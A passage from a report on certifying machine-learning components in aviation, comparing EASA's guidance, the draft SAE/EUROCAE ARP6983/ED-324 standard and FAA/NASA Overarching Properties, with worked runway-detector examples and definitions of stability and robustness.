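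Proposed Issue 03 seems more pragmatic. According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog essay on its opening chapters, it allows off-the-shelf models such as large language models under strict limits on criticality and with careful performance evaluation. For very large models, restricting criticality is more realistic than deactivation, because it limits the harm even from functions nobody has discovered.

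EASA is also cautious about letting applicants reuse networks it has already approved. An applicant who changes only the airport or the processor can use earlier evidence for many objectives, but verification of verification applies every time.

### Mitigation and limits on criticality

EASA expects some networks to remain too opaque to meet every objective on learning assurance and explainability. Under SRM-01, applicants judge whether the remaining risk needs an additional layer of protection. If it does, they provide one under SRM-02. For example, they can monitor the network's output and switch to a conventional backup system when something looks wrong, or let the crew turn the function off. This mitigation is meant to minimise the probability of "unintended or unexplainable outputs", but it cannot make up for an incomplete safety assessment.

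In EXP-09, EASA also asks applicants to provide recordings of operational data with enough information to detect and reconstruct deviations from expected behaviour. The organisation then uses the data for a continuous safety assessment, which includes checking whether inputs have drifted from the original ODD assumptions. This could reveal behaviour that testing missed, but only after it has occurred in operation.

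The limits on criticality are the firmest part of Issue 02. For supervised learning, EASA will initially accept no items at level A or B in an AI/ML constituent. For unsupervised learning, which finds patterns in unlabelled data, it will accept only level D in aircraft. EASA set these limits because operating experience is lacking and there are no accepted methods for the most demanding objectives. It also excludes networks that continue to learn in operation.

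Applicants cannot easily avoid these limits by changing the design. In conventional systems, independent backups can sometimes justify a lower assurance level for an individual part, but EASA does not allow this for items inside an AI/ML constituent. A monitor and a backup may therefore reduce the risk from a network, but the applicant still cannot develop the network at level C if its function would otherwise require level B.

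The assurance level also determines which objectives apply. At level D, the applicant must still test performance, stability and robustness, but EASA leaves LM-04, LM-11, IMP-06, EXP-02, EXP-03 and all three verification-of-verification objectives to the applicant's discretion. Because levels A and B are closed, the objectives most directly about unintended behaviour are compulsory for aircraft only at level C. Leaving them optional at level D is proportionate, since a failure there has only minor effects, but it also means that the first approved networks may provide little experience with these methods.

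### What the newer proposals change

NPA 2025-07 moves EASA's work from guidance towards regulation. EASA presents it as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, written in response to the European Union AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. It covers Level 1 and Level 2 systems that learn from data. *Navigating the Runway*, from the aviation training publisher Halldale, quotes EASA as "initially limiting the criticality level of AI systems" and preventing continuous learning in safety-related ones. The proposal therefore keeps the cautious approach of Issue 02.

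The specifications are generic, so EASA still has to connect them to the rules for aircraft, air traffic management and other areas. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would do this in 2026. In its paper for a September conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) listed NPA 2025-07 and Proposed Issue 03 among its recent work, but no second proposal. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* slides show this phase of the wider programme running until 2027.

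Proposed Issue 03 extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and to symbolic AI, which draws conclusions from explicit knowledge. It also covers Level 3 systems, which may operate with a remote human or none at all. EASA (2026) calls Issue 03 the final concept paper under its current roadmap and took comments until 12 August 2026. In early December, EASA's consultation page still described it as a proposed issue.

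According to Mefby's account of the opening chapters, the paper accepts that nobody can exhaustively verify a learning system and aims to bound and manage the uncertainty. It also uses the operational domain and the ODD as a "proxy" for tracing behaviour to requirements. An applicant could then show that an output occurred under conditions the system was supposed to handle, even if they couldn't explain the output.

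The ODD is a weak substitute for traceability. Engineers can use it to decide where they need evidence of good behaviour, and a monitor can check whether the network is operating inside it, but it cannot show why the network behaves as it does there. If the taxiing network's ODD included the whole day, the afternoon output that steered the aircraft away from the line would fall within it.

The other idea, "net safety benefit", would relax Issue 02's ban on reducing assurance levels. According to mefby, a system that demonstrably makes operations safer overall could qualify for a reduction of one level. An EASA board would decide each case. The most catastrophic failure conditions would not qualify, and no reduction could go below a set minimum. The argument is that certification has traditionally considered the harm a system might do without crediting the accidents it prevents. For example,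 a runway detector that warns crews about mistakes they now miss could save lives even if it sometimes fails.

But a lower level also requires less evidence. If EASA kept Issue 02's allocation of objectives and allowed a reduction from level C to level D, verification of verification would become optional. A benefit measured over many flights would then justify a less thorough search for rare conditions in which the network fails.

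## What does the joint SAE and EUROCAE standard add?

EASA's guidance applies in Europe, but most manufacturers want to sell the same aircraft in the United States too. For conventional software, EASA and the FAA both accept DO-178C, so an applicant can follow one process and show the results to both. SAE's G-34 committee and EUROCAE's WG-114 are writing a similar standard for machine learning, which SAE numbers ARP6983 and EUROCAE numbers ED-324. (Cofer's 2023 outline used an earlier SAE number, AS6983.)

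The standard is still a draft. Committee members described its seventh version in a presentation to an FAA meeting in August 2025 (SAE International and EUROCAE, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, 2025) and warned that the content might change.

Much of the draft standard, including the W-shaped process and learning assurance, also appears in EASA's guidance. EUROCAE's *Broadcast #24* (2026) describes the draft as aligned with EASA's concept papers. In an episode of EUROCAE's video series *AI in Aviation* (2025), committee members from EASA, Airbus and the engineering company KBR discussed how the draft and EASA's guidance trace to each other. The draft's main additions are that it fits learned components into the standards that engineers already use and takes a position on what makes a trained network correct.

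### The boundary around the learned part

In conventional development, engineers pass requirements down from systems, under ARP4754, to software items under DO-178C and electronic hardware items under DO-254. In its slides, the committee describes the low-level design of a trained model as "not directly traceable to functional needs", so the draft adds a layer between systems and items. Bezzecchi and colleagues compare it to DO-297, the standard for computers that several aircraft functions share.

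The new layer deals with the machine-learning constituent (MLC), which consists of one or more models and the data processing they need to run. System engineers treat the constituent as a single unit and write requirements for it in the usual way. Inside it, the draft's learning processes take over. A constituent can have two forms:

- **A container of items.** A runway detector might use one item to prepare the camera image, another to run the network on a graphics processor, and another to convert the network's output into runway corners. All of these items would belong to the constituent.
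- **Part of an item.** A small network that estimates a helicopter's weight might sit inside a larger conventional program. Only the network and the code that scales its inputs and outputs would belong to the constituent.

The data processing must be inside the boundary because the network's behaviour depends on it. Suppose the program used in training shrinks each image by replacing every block of four pixels with their average, while the program in the aircraft keeps only the first pixel of each block. If a distant runway light gives one block brightness values of 0, 0, 0 and 200, the network would receive 50 in training but 0 in flight, so the light would be missing from its input in flight.

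Both items could still pass their own tests, because the first produces an image of the required size and the second calculates the right result for the image it receives. More generally, Bezzecchi and colleagues argue that engineers have to run the parts together to check whether an implemented model still matches the trained one, because they cannot verify this item by item.

The boundary marks where learned behaviour can originate, which is useful to engineers because the aircraft also contains a lot of conventional code. A wrong output can still leave the constituent and affect other systems.

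### From requirements to hardware

*Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (2024) gives a simplified version of the draft's workflow, in which engineers derive the constituent's ODD from the system's ODD and the dataset from the constituent's. Combined with the processes that Bezzecchi and colleagues describe, the steps for a runway detector would be roughly these:

1. System engineers assess the hazards, set the assurance level and write requirements for the constituent, such as the highest acceptable rate of missed runways.
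2. The learning team refines these requirements and chooses a logical architecture. It might use one model to find the runway and another to find its corners.
3. The team defines the constituent's ODD, then collects, prepares and divides the data to match.
4. It builds, trains and optimises the models.
5. It turns each model into one or more descriptions from which other engineers can implement it.
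6. Software and hardware teams implement these descriptions under DO-178C and DO-254.
7. Engineers check that the implemented constituent performs as well as the trained one, and then verify it in the complete system.

As it works, the learning team validates the constituent's requirements and architecture, and verifies the datasets, data processing and trained model against the requirements.

The model descriptions resemble a proposal by Dmitriev and colleagues, limited to level D, to give a finished network to the software team as a design. The draft extends to level C by adding objectives for the data and training behind the design. These objectives give the authority much more to examine than a finished network, though they don't explain the weights.

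DO-178C and DO-254 stay unchanged, so suppliers can start preparing before the new standard appears. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025) describes a specialised processor for neural networks. Its engineers already treat adherence to the two existing standards as a key consideration for their compiler, which translates a network into instructions for the processor.

### How the draft limits the risk

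The committee's slides describe the draft as a systematic way to "limit" development errors and unintended behaviour at the system level. This goal is more modest, and probably more realistic, than that of DO-178C, which aims for confidence that unintended functionality is absent.

The standard's first issue covers only supervised learning that ends before the system enters service. The network therefore cannot learn new behaviour in operation, and engineers can measure its outputs against labelled examples. But the taxiing network that steered by a shadow could have met both conditions, so the restriction does not prevent a network from learning such behaviour before its weights are frozen.

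The draft also limits the standard to networks whose failures would do limited harm. Applicants still carry out a functional hazard assessment, and they cannot use the standard if the result is above level C for aircraft, or above the corresponding levels for air traffic systems. Durand and colleagues rated an undetected runway as a major failure condition, which corresponds to level C, so a detector with no worse effect would qualify. If detecting a false runway could have a hazardous effect, the detector would need level B and would not qualify.

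This limit works well against unspecified behaviour because a hazard assessment starts from the effects of a wrong output, whatever caused it. Safety engineers can assess what happens if the detector reports a nonexistent runway without knowing whether a motorway, a canal or a dirty lens might cause the error. The assessment limits the severity of the consequences but doesn't estimate how often they will occur.

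To address the frequency, the draft relies on system-level requirements for performance, data quality and the development process. The number of objectives and the amount of evidence depend on the safety effect, so a level C function needs more of both than a level D one. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee, which includes members from the authorities, has not agreed on any initial guidance for levels A and B.

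The slides leave open whether an independent backup could lower the level required of the network. EASA's Issue 02 does not allow this. If the final standard did, a network developed at level C could contribute to a more critical function, and the safety argument would depend heavily on the backup.

### What makes a trained model correct

According to SAE International and EUROCAE, a deployed model is software, so it "is either correct and qualified" or incorrect and not qualified. Supporting hardware, such as sensors and graphics processors, counts as "random hardware", which presumably means engineers can estimate how often it fails by chance.

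It makes sense to treat the model differently, because software errors recur whenever the same input does. Two copies of a network would both fail on the same image, but engineers might assume that they would rarely fail together if they treated the network's error rate like the failure rate of a pump.

However, the slides call the approach "performance-based" and describe safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". By that definition, a model is correct if its measured performance meets the thresholds. The objection is that this leaves the model's individual responses unspecified.

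Suppose a requirement allows a runway detector to fail on fewer than 1 in 100 approaches. Engineers test two detectors on the same 10,000 approaches, 200 of them in low sun.

| Detector | Failures in other light (9,800 approaches) | Failures in low sun (200 approaches) | Overall failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 79 | 1 | 0.8% |
| B | 0 | 80 | 0.8% |

Both detectors meet the threshold and would count as correct, although B fails on 40 per cent of approaches in low sun. So "correct" means much less for the detectors than for the landing gear warning, where a single missed warning would violate the requirement.

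The applicant could add a threshold for low sun, which B would fail, but only if somebody thought to treat low sun separately. Even then, the threshold would limit the number of failures, not what the detector does when it fails. It might report no runway or report one on a taxiway. A separate limit on mistaking a taxiway for a runway, which is dangerous, would help, but showing that the detector meets a very low limit would again require an impractical number of tests.

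A model can also be correct and qualified with open problem reports, records of known problems that the developers have not fixed. If engineers noticed detector B's weakness, they could record it, and safety assessors could consider whether to forbid using the detector in low sun. This is a sensible way to handle unintended behaviour that somebody has found, but it doesn't help with behaviour that nobody has noticed.

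Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA considers the draft too focused on the development process and not focused enough on evaluating the model that goes on board. The three taxiing networks support this view, because only testing the finished networks on afternoon images could have separated the good one from the others. But a process that compares the data with the ODD makes it more likely that someone will include such images, so applicants need both the process and the evaluation.

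### Different ceilings for air traffic systems

The draft also covers ground systems for air traffic management, which use different assurance scales from aircraft. DO-278A, the counterpart of DO-178C for ground systems, has assurance levels (ALs) from 1, the most demanding, to 6. AL 3 corresponds to level C in an aircraft. A European standard, ED-153, has software assurance levels (SWALs) from 1 to 4.

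EASA's Issue 02 excludes AL 1 to 3 and SWAL 1 and 2, so it is one step stricter than the draft on both scales.

| Scale | Most demanding level allowed by Draft 7 | Most demanding level allowed by EASA's Issue 02 |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft (DAL) | C | C |
| Air traffic, DO-278A (AL) | 3 | 4 |
| Air traffic, ED-153 (SWAL) | 2 | 3 |

A supplier whose air traffic tool needed AL 3 could therefore follow the whole standard and still fall outside EASA's guidance. The two versions still differ, and Issue 02 remains EASA's latest completed guidance. EASA's overview for the September 2026 conference of aviation authorities mentions neither ceiling.

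The difference matters because EASA wants the standard to serve both aircraft and air traffic systems. Bezzecchi and colleagues list this among EASA's conditions for recognising the standard. EASA also wants the standard to keep covering the whole development of constituents and models, and to reflect a wide range of industry experience.

### A publication date that keeps moving

The joint committee was formed in 2019. After its Statement of Concerns, it published a 25-page taxonomy of AI techniques in December 2024. SAE International describes the taxonomy as containing no guidance, objectives or safety considerations. The standard has taken much longer than expected. In June 2024, *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* gave the second quarter of 2025 as the expected date for a first public version.

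SAE's first ballot closed on 7 April 2025 with about 1,800 comments. A public consultation then ran from 1 August to mid-September (EUROCAE, *Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). At the time, the committee planned a second SAE ballot for March 2026 and publication in June.

By April 2026, EUROCAE was aiming to publish the standard in the third quarter. It reported that the group had worked through all the "non-concurrence" comments, in which reviewers object to publishing the text as it stands. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gave the same target, but the standard was not published that quarter.

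In early December 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence* page still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December and a committee meeting on 7 December. The target date may just mean "by the end of the year", since the page also gives 31 December as the publication date of the committee's two finished reports, which came out on 30 April 2021 and 12 December 2024.

The delay affects EASA, which is writing rules in response to the EU AI Act. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA was concerned about whether the standard would be ready in time to support those rules. Its first proposal, in November 2025, referred to the draft standard. Even after publication, EASA and the FAA will each have to recognise the standard before applicants can rely on it as a means of compliance. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that duplicated certification work could make machine learning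 too expensive to use if the authorities do not agree on a common process.

The first issue leaves out human factors and information security, which the committee is covering in separate reports, also due by 31 December. Three more documents have a target date of 30 June 2027: supporting information for the standard, a set of use cases, and an analysis of what the standard would need in order to cover reinforcement learning. The committee originally planned the use cases for the second quarter of 2026. If both current targets hold, applicants will wait six months after the standard is issued for worked examples of how to apply it, including how strict its performance thresholds should be.

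The joint standard will not cover reinforcement learning until a second issue, although EASA's Proposed Issue 03 already does. Thresholds will be harder to set for reinforcement learning, because a system that learns by trial and error usually has no labelled answers for engineers to check each output against.

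## What do the FAA and NASA propose?

The FAA would rather judge the finished network than the process used to develop it. Research it has sponsored since 2015 takes a similar approach and has produced the Overarching Properties, three properties that a product should have before an authority approves it, whatever steps its developers followed. One of them, innocuity, concerns behaviour that no requirement calls for.

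### Three properties instead of prescribed steps

The properties came out of an FAA workshop where engineers looked for the few ideas behind the many objectives in standards such as DO-178C. Holloway (2019), in *Understanding the Overarching Properties*, a NASA memorandum, defines them roughly as follows:

- Intent means that the written record of what the product should do correctly and completely reflects what the stakeholders want. This includes whatever the regulations and the safety assessment demand.
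- Correctness means that the product does what this record says under foreseeable operating conditions.
- Innocuity means that any part of the product that the record does not call for "has no unacceptable impact". An impact is unacceptable if it compromises the safety assessment.

Holloway gives two reasons for including innocuity. Developers may reuse a component but need only some of its functions, and their design decisions may lead to derived requirements. In both cases, the product contains something the stakeholders never asked for. For example, the maintenance flag in the landing gear warning could stay if the safety engineers showed that it worked only on the ground and could do no harm there.

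Innocuity requires only that unintended behaviour be acceptably safe. This suits a neural network better than requiring that it have no unintended behaviour, which nobody could show for a runway detector. For example, a detector that mistakes motorways for runways could pass if the autopilot ignored all detections more than a few miles from a known airport.

The properties would add another route to approval, so applicants could still use DO-178C. Holloway acknowledges that the new route depends on the assumption that no product could have all three properties and still be unfit to fly. The working group had challenged doubters since 2016 to think of such a product, and by 2019 nobody had. This is weak evidence because so few products had gone through the process.

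The group first tried to write criteria for deciding whether a product has the properties, but European case studies in 2018 found deficiencies in the criteria. It then turned to explicit arguments, in which an applicant claims that the product has a property, lists the premises that would make the claim true, and supplies evidence for each premise.

### A battery monitor and a runway

Researchers at GE have tried this for the FAA on neural networks. *Assurance of Machine Learning-Based Aerospace Systems* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2023) begins with a backup battery that powers the flight data recorder for several minutes if the normal supply fails. Two networks estimate the battery's condition so that it needs fewer maintenance cycles. A failure has only minor effects, which corresponds to level D.

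Daw and Holloway report in *From Skepticism to Understanding* that, for the part that estimates the battery's health, the team established innocuity but could not fully demonstrate intent or correctness because of doubts about whether the data were representative. Innocuity depends largely on what the rest of the system does with the network's outputs, so it can hold for a network that nobody has shown to work well.

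In *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) take a harder test case, a hypothetical system that steers an aircraft to the runway centreline after touchdown, which they assume is level A. Cameras on the nose and both wings feed three separate perception units. Each unit has a filter that rejects unusual images and a network that outputs the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its angle to it. The flight management system combines the results and sends commands to the autopilot. A person can override the autopilot in only one of the system's two versions.

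The network already existed. Its developers had trained it on images from a flight simulator, all showing the same runway from the right wing of the same type of aircraft. They cropped each image and reduced it to 8 by 16 grey pixels to keep the network simple. They also trained versions on images taken in only one kind of light. The table gives the average squared error on test images, summed over the two outputs.

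| Training images | Morning test | Afternoon test | Overcast test | Night test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning only | 2.3 | 4.7 | 2.9 | 103.4 |
| Night only | 69.6 | 71.1 | 58.1 | 21.6 |
| All four conditions | 3.2 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 15.7 |

The morning network's error is twice as large in the afternoon as in the morning, and about 45 times as large at night. Training on all four conditions greatly reduces the error, but at night it is still about five times the average error in the other three. Since the figures combine errors in distance and angle, they do not show how far from the centreline an aircraft would end up.

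### The evidence under each property

The argument for each property has its own premises:

| Property | What the premises cover | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Requirements, development data and limits on use | The development data suit the foreseeable operating conditions and contain no malicious or incorrect samples |
| Correctness | Training, test data and verification | The team that qualifies the network uses data that its developers never saw |
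| Innocuity | Failure conditions and their mitigation | The flight management system announces a failure if all three units disagree for ten cycles in a row |

Paul and colleagues limit the argument to the filter and the network. They assume that engineers will separately verify the software that prepares the images and the systems that use the outputs, for example under DO-178C. They also assume that the images are prepared the same way in training, testing and flight.

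The report contains no finished safety case. Its premises are generic, and an applicant must decide what evidence would support them. One example requirement is that the training data include every known variation, apart from adversarial ones, that can affect the output. Paul and colleagues treat the quality of this requirement as out of scope, but its quality matters for unspecified behaviour, because the taxiing network that followed a shadow could have met the requirement if nobody had listed shadow position as a variation.

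The example requirements for the perception unit and its network also mention only the aircraft's angle. On a strict reading, no requirement calls for the distance from the centreline, an output the flight management system uses to steer. This is probably an oversight in an example, but it shows how easily a missing requirement can move a part from correctness to innocuity.

### The innocuity argument step by step

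In outline, the argument for innocuity runs:

1. The safety assessment identifies every failure condition of the component, meaning every behaviour that could contribute to an unacceptable impact.
2. For each failure condition, a requirement on the component or on a system that receives its outputs provides adequate mitigation.
3. Therefore, no behaviour of the component can have an unacceptable impact.
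4. Therefore, no part of the component that the requirements do not call for can have one.

The fourth step looks the weakest, because a network has no separable extra part like the maintenance flag. Paul and colleagues avoid the problem by applying the first two steps to the whole component. If nothing the component does can cause unacceptable harm, then neither can any extra part, wherever it is. The argument is valid, but it now depends on finding every failure condition. They concede that it is hard to prove that every one has been found, and their list for the runway system is deliberately incomplete.

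A defender could reply that the list need not mention shadows or motorways, because each network outputs only two numbers, and each number can only be right, wrong or missing. Safety engineers can cover every cause of a wrong number by asking what happens when the number is wrong. This is a good reply for a component with so few outputs, though the engineers would still have to consider how large an error is and how long it lasts. The argument then depends on the second step, which requires the rest of the system to cope with any wrong number.

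The example mitigation is not enough for that. Suppose the aircraft is on the centreline and the three units report that it is 0, 5 and 5 metres to the right. Two units agree, so no announcement is required, even though both are wrong. If all three report 5 metres, comparing them does not reveal the error.

Such agreement is plausible if the networks learned from similar data and receive images of the same runway in the same light. Suppose each unit is badly wrong on 1 landing in 10,000. If failures were independent, all three would fail together on 1 landing in a trillion. But if 1 per cent of failures have a cause that affects all three units alike, they would fail together on about 1 landing in a million. With one landing per two-hour flight, the limit for a catastrophic failure condition is 1 landing in 500 million, so the rate of shared failures would be 500 times the limit.

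Even if the error is detected and announced, the aircraft is left without steering data. The hazard assessment rates both loss of lateral steering and incorrect steering as catastrophic, so detecting the error only replaces one catastrophic condition with another unless a pilot or a backup system can take over. Paul and colleagues call the use of three units a "simple notional example", and a real design would need more, but their argument shows which claim the design has to support.

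They also list questions that remain open:

- how to define an unusual image precisely enough to build the filter
- how to estimate a network's probability of failure
- how to test whether data are representative of complex conditions
- how to detect a network's failures in operation
- whether the arguments can make use of explanations of the network.

The second question is especially serious at level A. Without a failure probability for each network, nobody can calculate whether the three together are reliable enough.

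### NASA's two claims about a learned component

In *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, NASA researchers Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024) want applicants to provide evidence that a machine-learning constituent contributes correctly and consistently to the aircraft's intended functions and does not contribute to the aircraft's failure conditions.

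The second claim resembles innocuity but is broader, because it also covers behaviour that the requirements allow. For example, if a runway detector is allowed to fail on 1 approach in 10,000, failures at that rate meet the requirement. Each one can still contribute to an accident, so the applicant has to consider them too.

To support both claims, Agogino and colleagues look for two properties in the model. One is generalisation. The other is robustness, a word they use mainly for what this report calls stability, although they also expect acceptable responses to inputs from outside the ODD. They list seven characteristics of data:

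| Characteristic | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Representativeness | Conditions appear in the same proportions as in service |
| Relevance | The data suit the function and its operating environment |
| Completeness | The data cover the ODD sufficiently, including valid combinations of conditions |
| Accuracy | Values and labels are close to the truth |
| Balance | Each possible answer appears about equally often |
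| Bias | The proportions differ systematically from those in service |
| Validity | The data are representative and relevant, which in turn requires accuracy and completeness |

A training dataset cannot always have every desirable property. Suppose a network reports whether a runway is clear, and a vehicle is on the runway in 1 of 100 images from service. A network that always answers "clear" would be right 99 per cent of the time. Developers can discourage this by training on equal numbers of images of clear and blocked runways, but that dataset is no longer representative. Agogino and colleagues accept such bias as desirable in classification. The applicant would still need a representative test set to estimate how often the network errs in service.

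Under accuracy, they add that data should not accidentally encode unintended behaviour, which can happen when it all comes from one source. The simulator images in the runway project carry this risk because a network could rely on a feature found only on that runway or in the simulator's graphics.

Brat, in *Are we ready for the first EASA guidance*, describes how NASA dealt with a related problem in video. Successive frames are so alike that a network tested on one may already have trained on a nearly identical one. The team therefore assigned whole blocks of video to either the training or the test set and discarded frames near the edges of the test blocks. It also built several test sets that differed increasingly from the training images, to measure how much change the network could tolerate. These tests show more about how the network performs in unfamiliar conditions than a single average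 does, but someone still has to choose how the images differ.

Adaptive stress testing relies less on such choices. A learning program repeatedly changes the conditions in a simulation, searching for those that make the system fail. Agogino and colleagues value it because it starts from high-level requirements and does not depend on developers knowing where the weaknesses are. It could therefore expose unexpected behaviour, provided the simulator can reproduce the conditions that trigger it.

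The FAA and NASA proposals do not specify how much evidence is enough at each assurance level. Neogi (2024), also from NASA, raised the question of sufficient evidence at an FAA meeting that March, in *Approach and Guiding Principles for Developing AI/ML Components and their Standards*. Paul and colleagues' runway argument names its premises but does not specify how strong the evidence for each one must be.

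### The FAA's roadmap and what followed

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* appeared in 2024. According to Pham (2024), in *FAA Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence Safety*, an advisory committee had recommended in 2022 that the agency start working on the subject. Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise the roadmap's seven principles:

- Work within the existing aviation safety system unless its methods are clearly insufficient.
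- Make sure that AI is safe, and look for ways in which it can improve safety.
- Do not treat AI as a person, because its designers remain responsible for it.
- Distinguish "learned" systems, which stay fixed in service, from "learning" ones, which keep changing.
- Proceed step by step from less critical functions.
- Gain early experience where the risk is lower, such as in experimental aircraft, drones and cargo operations.
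- Rely on standards that industry develops by consensus.

Bezzecchi and colleagues interpret the third principle as requiring that AI decisions be traceable to requirements, but Paul and colleagues cite the same roadmap for the point that engineers cannot always identify parts of a network and trace them to requirements. The two readings are compatible if traceability means linking the network's measured behaviour to requirements, but not if it means explaining the weights.

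The FAA settles new questions in issue papers, which record what it and an applicant have agreed for a particular project, rather than through detailed rules in the roadmap. Collins Aerospace used this process for its small network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. It submitted a description of the network and its ODD, the training data and process, and test results. The FAA approved an issue paper that sets out how such evidence can show compliance. The case is a useful precedent for new kinds of evidence, but it hardly tests how to handle dangerous unintended behaviour, because the function is at level D and a pilot decides whether to follow the advice.

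The agency has also continued its technical exchange meetings with industry. At the August 2025 meeting, Agogino (2025) summarised NASA research related to the FAA's challenges in *AI Verification Tools*. The FAA published the runway report in July 2026, with a notice that it is not FAA policy. According to the report, the Overarching Properties are still under consideration as the foundation for a means of compliance, so an applicant who wants to use them would presumably have to negotiate their use with the FAA for each project.

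At these meetings, the FAA has described six characteristics that applicants should turn into requirements and support with evidence from the deployed system. They are the model's precision, behaviour, expected error, level of confidence and sensitivity to changes in input, and the completeness of its data. Bezzecchi and colleagues report an unusual definition of "behaviour", in which an output counts as intended if its input is inside the ODD and unintended if its input is outside.

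That definition is easy to apply but leaves out the most troublesome cases. If the ODD covered the whole day, even the taxiing network's dangerous afternoon steering would count as intended behaviour.

### Two routes to approval

In their paper for a September 2025 conference in Venice, Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the American approach as applications first and the European one as standards first.

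| | FAA | EASA |
|---|---|---|
| Order of work | Learn from individual projects, then standardise | Write general guidance, then approve projects |
| Instrument for early projects | Issue papers | Special conditions and certification review items |
| Main emphasis | Evidence about the deployed system | Assurance throughout the learning process |
| Criticality at first | Narrow, less critical functions, such as level D advice | Nothing at level A or B |

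The FAA and EASA differ more in the order of work than in the evidence they ask for. The FAA's "sensitivity" corresponds to EASA's "stability", its "expected error" is close to EASA's "generalisation", and both authorities want complete data. EASA also requires tests on the version of the network that flies. An applicant who planned for both authorities from the start could probably submit many of the same results to each.

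Bezzecchi and colleagues recommend that both authorities recognise the joint standard once it appears. Until then, they suggest that the authorities accept each other's findings under the existing safety agreement between the United States and the EU, and run joint pilot projects. The prospects look reasonable for levels C and D, but poor for a level A system such as the runway example, even with a good argument for innocuity, because neither EASA's current guidance nor the draft standard covers such a system.

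### How much to leave to judgement

Daw and Holloway argue that new technology needs a method of this kind. An established standard fixes the objectives, so the applicant and the authority negotiate only how to meet them. For neural networks, there is no broad agreement on the objectives, so the applicant has to justify those too. Writing out the argument lets reviewers challenge it. In the runway example, they can see that safety depends on the three units not failing together, whereas a checklist might record only that the system has three units.

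AIA, the trade association for American aerospace manufacturers, wants authorities to evaluate AI by its role in the whole system rather than regulate the model itself. This gives industry another reason to like innocuity, under which a mitigation elsewhere in the aircraft counts as much as an improvement to the network.

Critics worry that so much freedom will lead to inconsistent decisions. According to the engineering consultancy Patmos' *Overarching Properties* page, people at the 2016 public workshop raised concerns about training, consistency, oversight and acceptance by other authorities. Key terms leave room for disagreement. Holloway defines foreseeable conditions as all known ones, and warns against dismissing rare conditions or trying to cover everything imaginable. One reviewer might insist on tests with condensation on the camera lens, while another might consider them unnecessary.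 Holloway also admits that methods for evaluating arguments are not foolproof and take training and experience to apply.

Existing standards involve judgement too, and Holloway points out that nobody has proved them sufficient in the abstract either. But they have a record of decades of safe flights, which arguments about neural networks lack. The objection is therefore strongest at level A, where a persuasive but mistaken argument could kill people. At level D, authorities can tolerate mistakes and learn from them.

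More precise premises would leave less to judgement. Daw and Holloway would put the required degree of robustness under intent and the tests for it under correctness, while innocuity would cover safety beyond the tested inputs. Reviewers can check whether a slight change in brightness moves the estimated position by more than half a metre, but they have much more room to disagree about an applicant's claim to have found every failure condition.

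## What do stability and robustness properties show?

Engineers cannot write down everything a runway detector should do, but they can list properties that every acceptable detector must have and reject networks that lack them. For example, they can limit how far the estimated position may move when the brightness of an image changes slightly. This requirement is precise, even though it does not give the right position for any image.

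### Stability, monotonicity and output bounds

Stability means that small, expected changes to the input cause only small changes in the output. Let f be the network, x an input such as an image, and x′ a slightly altered copy. The network is locally stable at x if

‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ δ for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

The double bars denote distance, which for images here means the largest change in any one pixel. ε is the size of the disturbance, and δ is the largest acceptable change in the output. When the output is a category, such as "runway" or "no runway", δ is zero. Both letters had other meanings in the formulas for test results, and EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), the final report of the MLEAP research project, uses ε for the output and δ for the disturbance.

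The simple detector reports a runway whenever the score 0.46x₁ − 0.44x₂ is positive. If each input changes by at most 0.1, the score changes by at most 0.1 × (0.46 + 0.44) = 0.09. For inputs of 1 and 0.5, the score is 0.24, so no such change can alter the answer, and the detector is stable there. For inputs of 1 and 1.1, the score is −0.024, and a small change can turn "no runway" into "runway".

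The score never changes by more than 0.9 times the largest change in an input, whatever the starting point. A number L that limits a network in this way is a Lipschitz constant, and it gives a global property:

‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ L · ‖x′ − x‖ for all x and x′ in the ODD

A detector that outputs "runway" for some inputs and "no runway" for others cannot be stable everywhere, because even the slightest change to an input at the boundary between them can change the output. A global stability requirement for categorical outputs therefore has to exempt inputs near that boundary.

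Two other properties concern the general shape of the function:

- Monotonicity means that the output never falls when a chosen input rises. The network whose predicted braking distance fell as the speed rose did not have this property.
- An output bound means that a ≤ f(x) ≤ b for every x in the ODD. For example, a weight estimator should never report less than the weight of the empty helicopter.

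Most current methods check local properties, which are easier to state and verify. According to the MLEAP report published by EASA, global properties suit networks whose individual inputs have a meaning, as in collision avoidance, because engineers can specify which values of a speed or a bearing are valid. Engineers have no comparable way to specify which combinations of pixels are valid.

### Why fog needs a different requirement

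Robustness means acceptable behaviour under adverse, rare or out-of-domain inputs, such as fog, snow, a faulty sensor or an image of a motorway. *MLEAP* (Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues) points out that the ISO/IEC standards also use the word for stability, while EASA distinguishes the two.

EASA's separation of stability from robustness is useful because the stability formula is unsuitable for fog: a good detector changes its answer when fog hides the runway. The applicant has to state what output is acceptable in each condition, for example a larger position error in light snow and "no runway" in dense fog.

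Making ε larger does not help, because pixel distance is a poor measure of changes in weather or viewpoint. Suppose the runway markings have a brightness of 200 and the asphalt 50. If the camera turns slightly and the picture shifts by one pixel, pixels at the edges of the markings change by 150. Replacing the picture with a uniform grey of 125 changes no pixel by more than 75. By this measure, the blank picture is closer to the original than the shifted one. If ε were large enough to cover the shift, the detector would also have to report the same runway in the blank picture.

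Measures that combine the changes in all pixels avoid this result but have a similar problem. If the shift changes 400 edge pixels by 150 each, it counts the same as changing each pixel in a 20 × 20 patch by 150, which could erase a distant runway.

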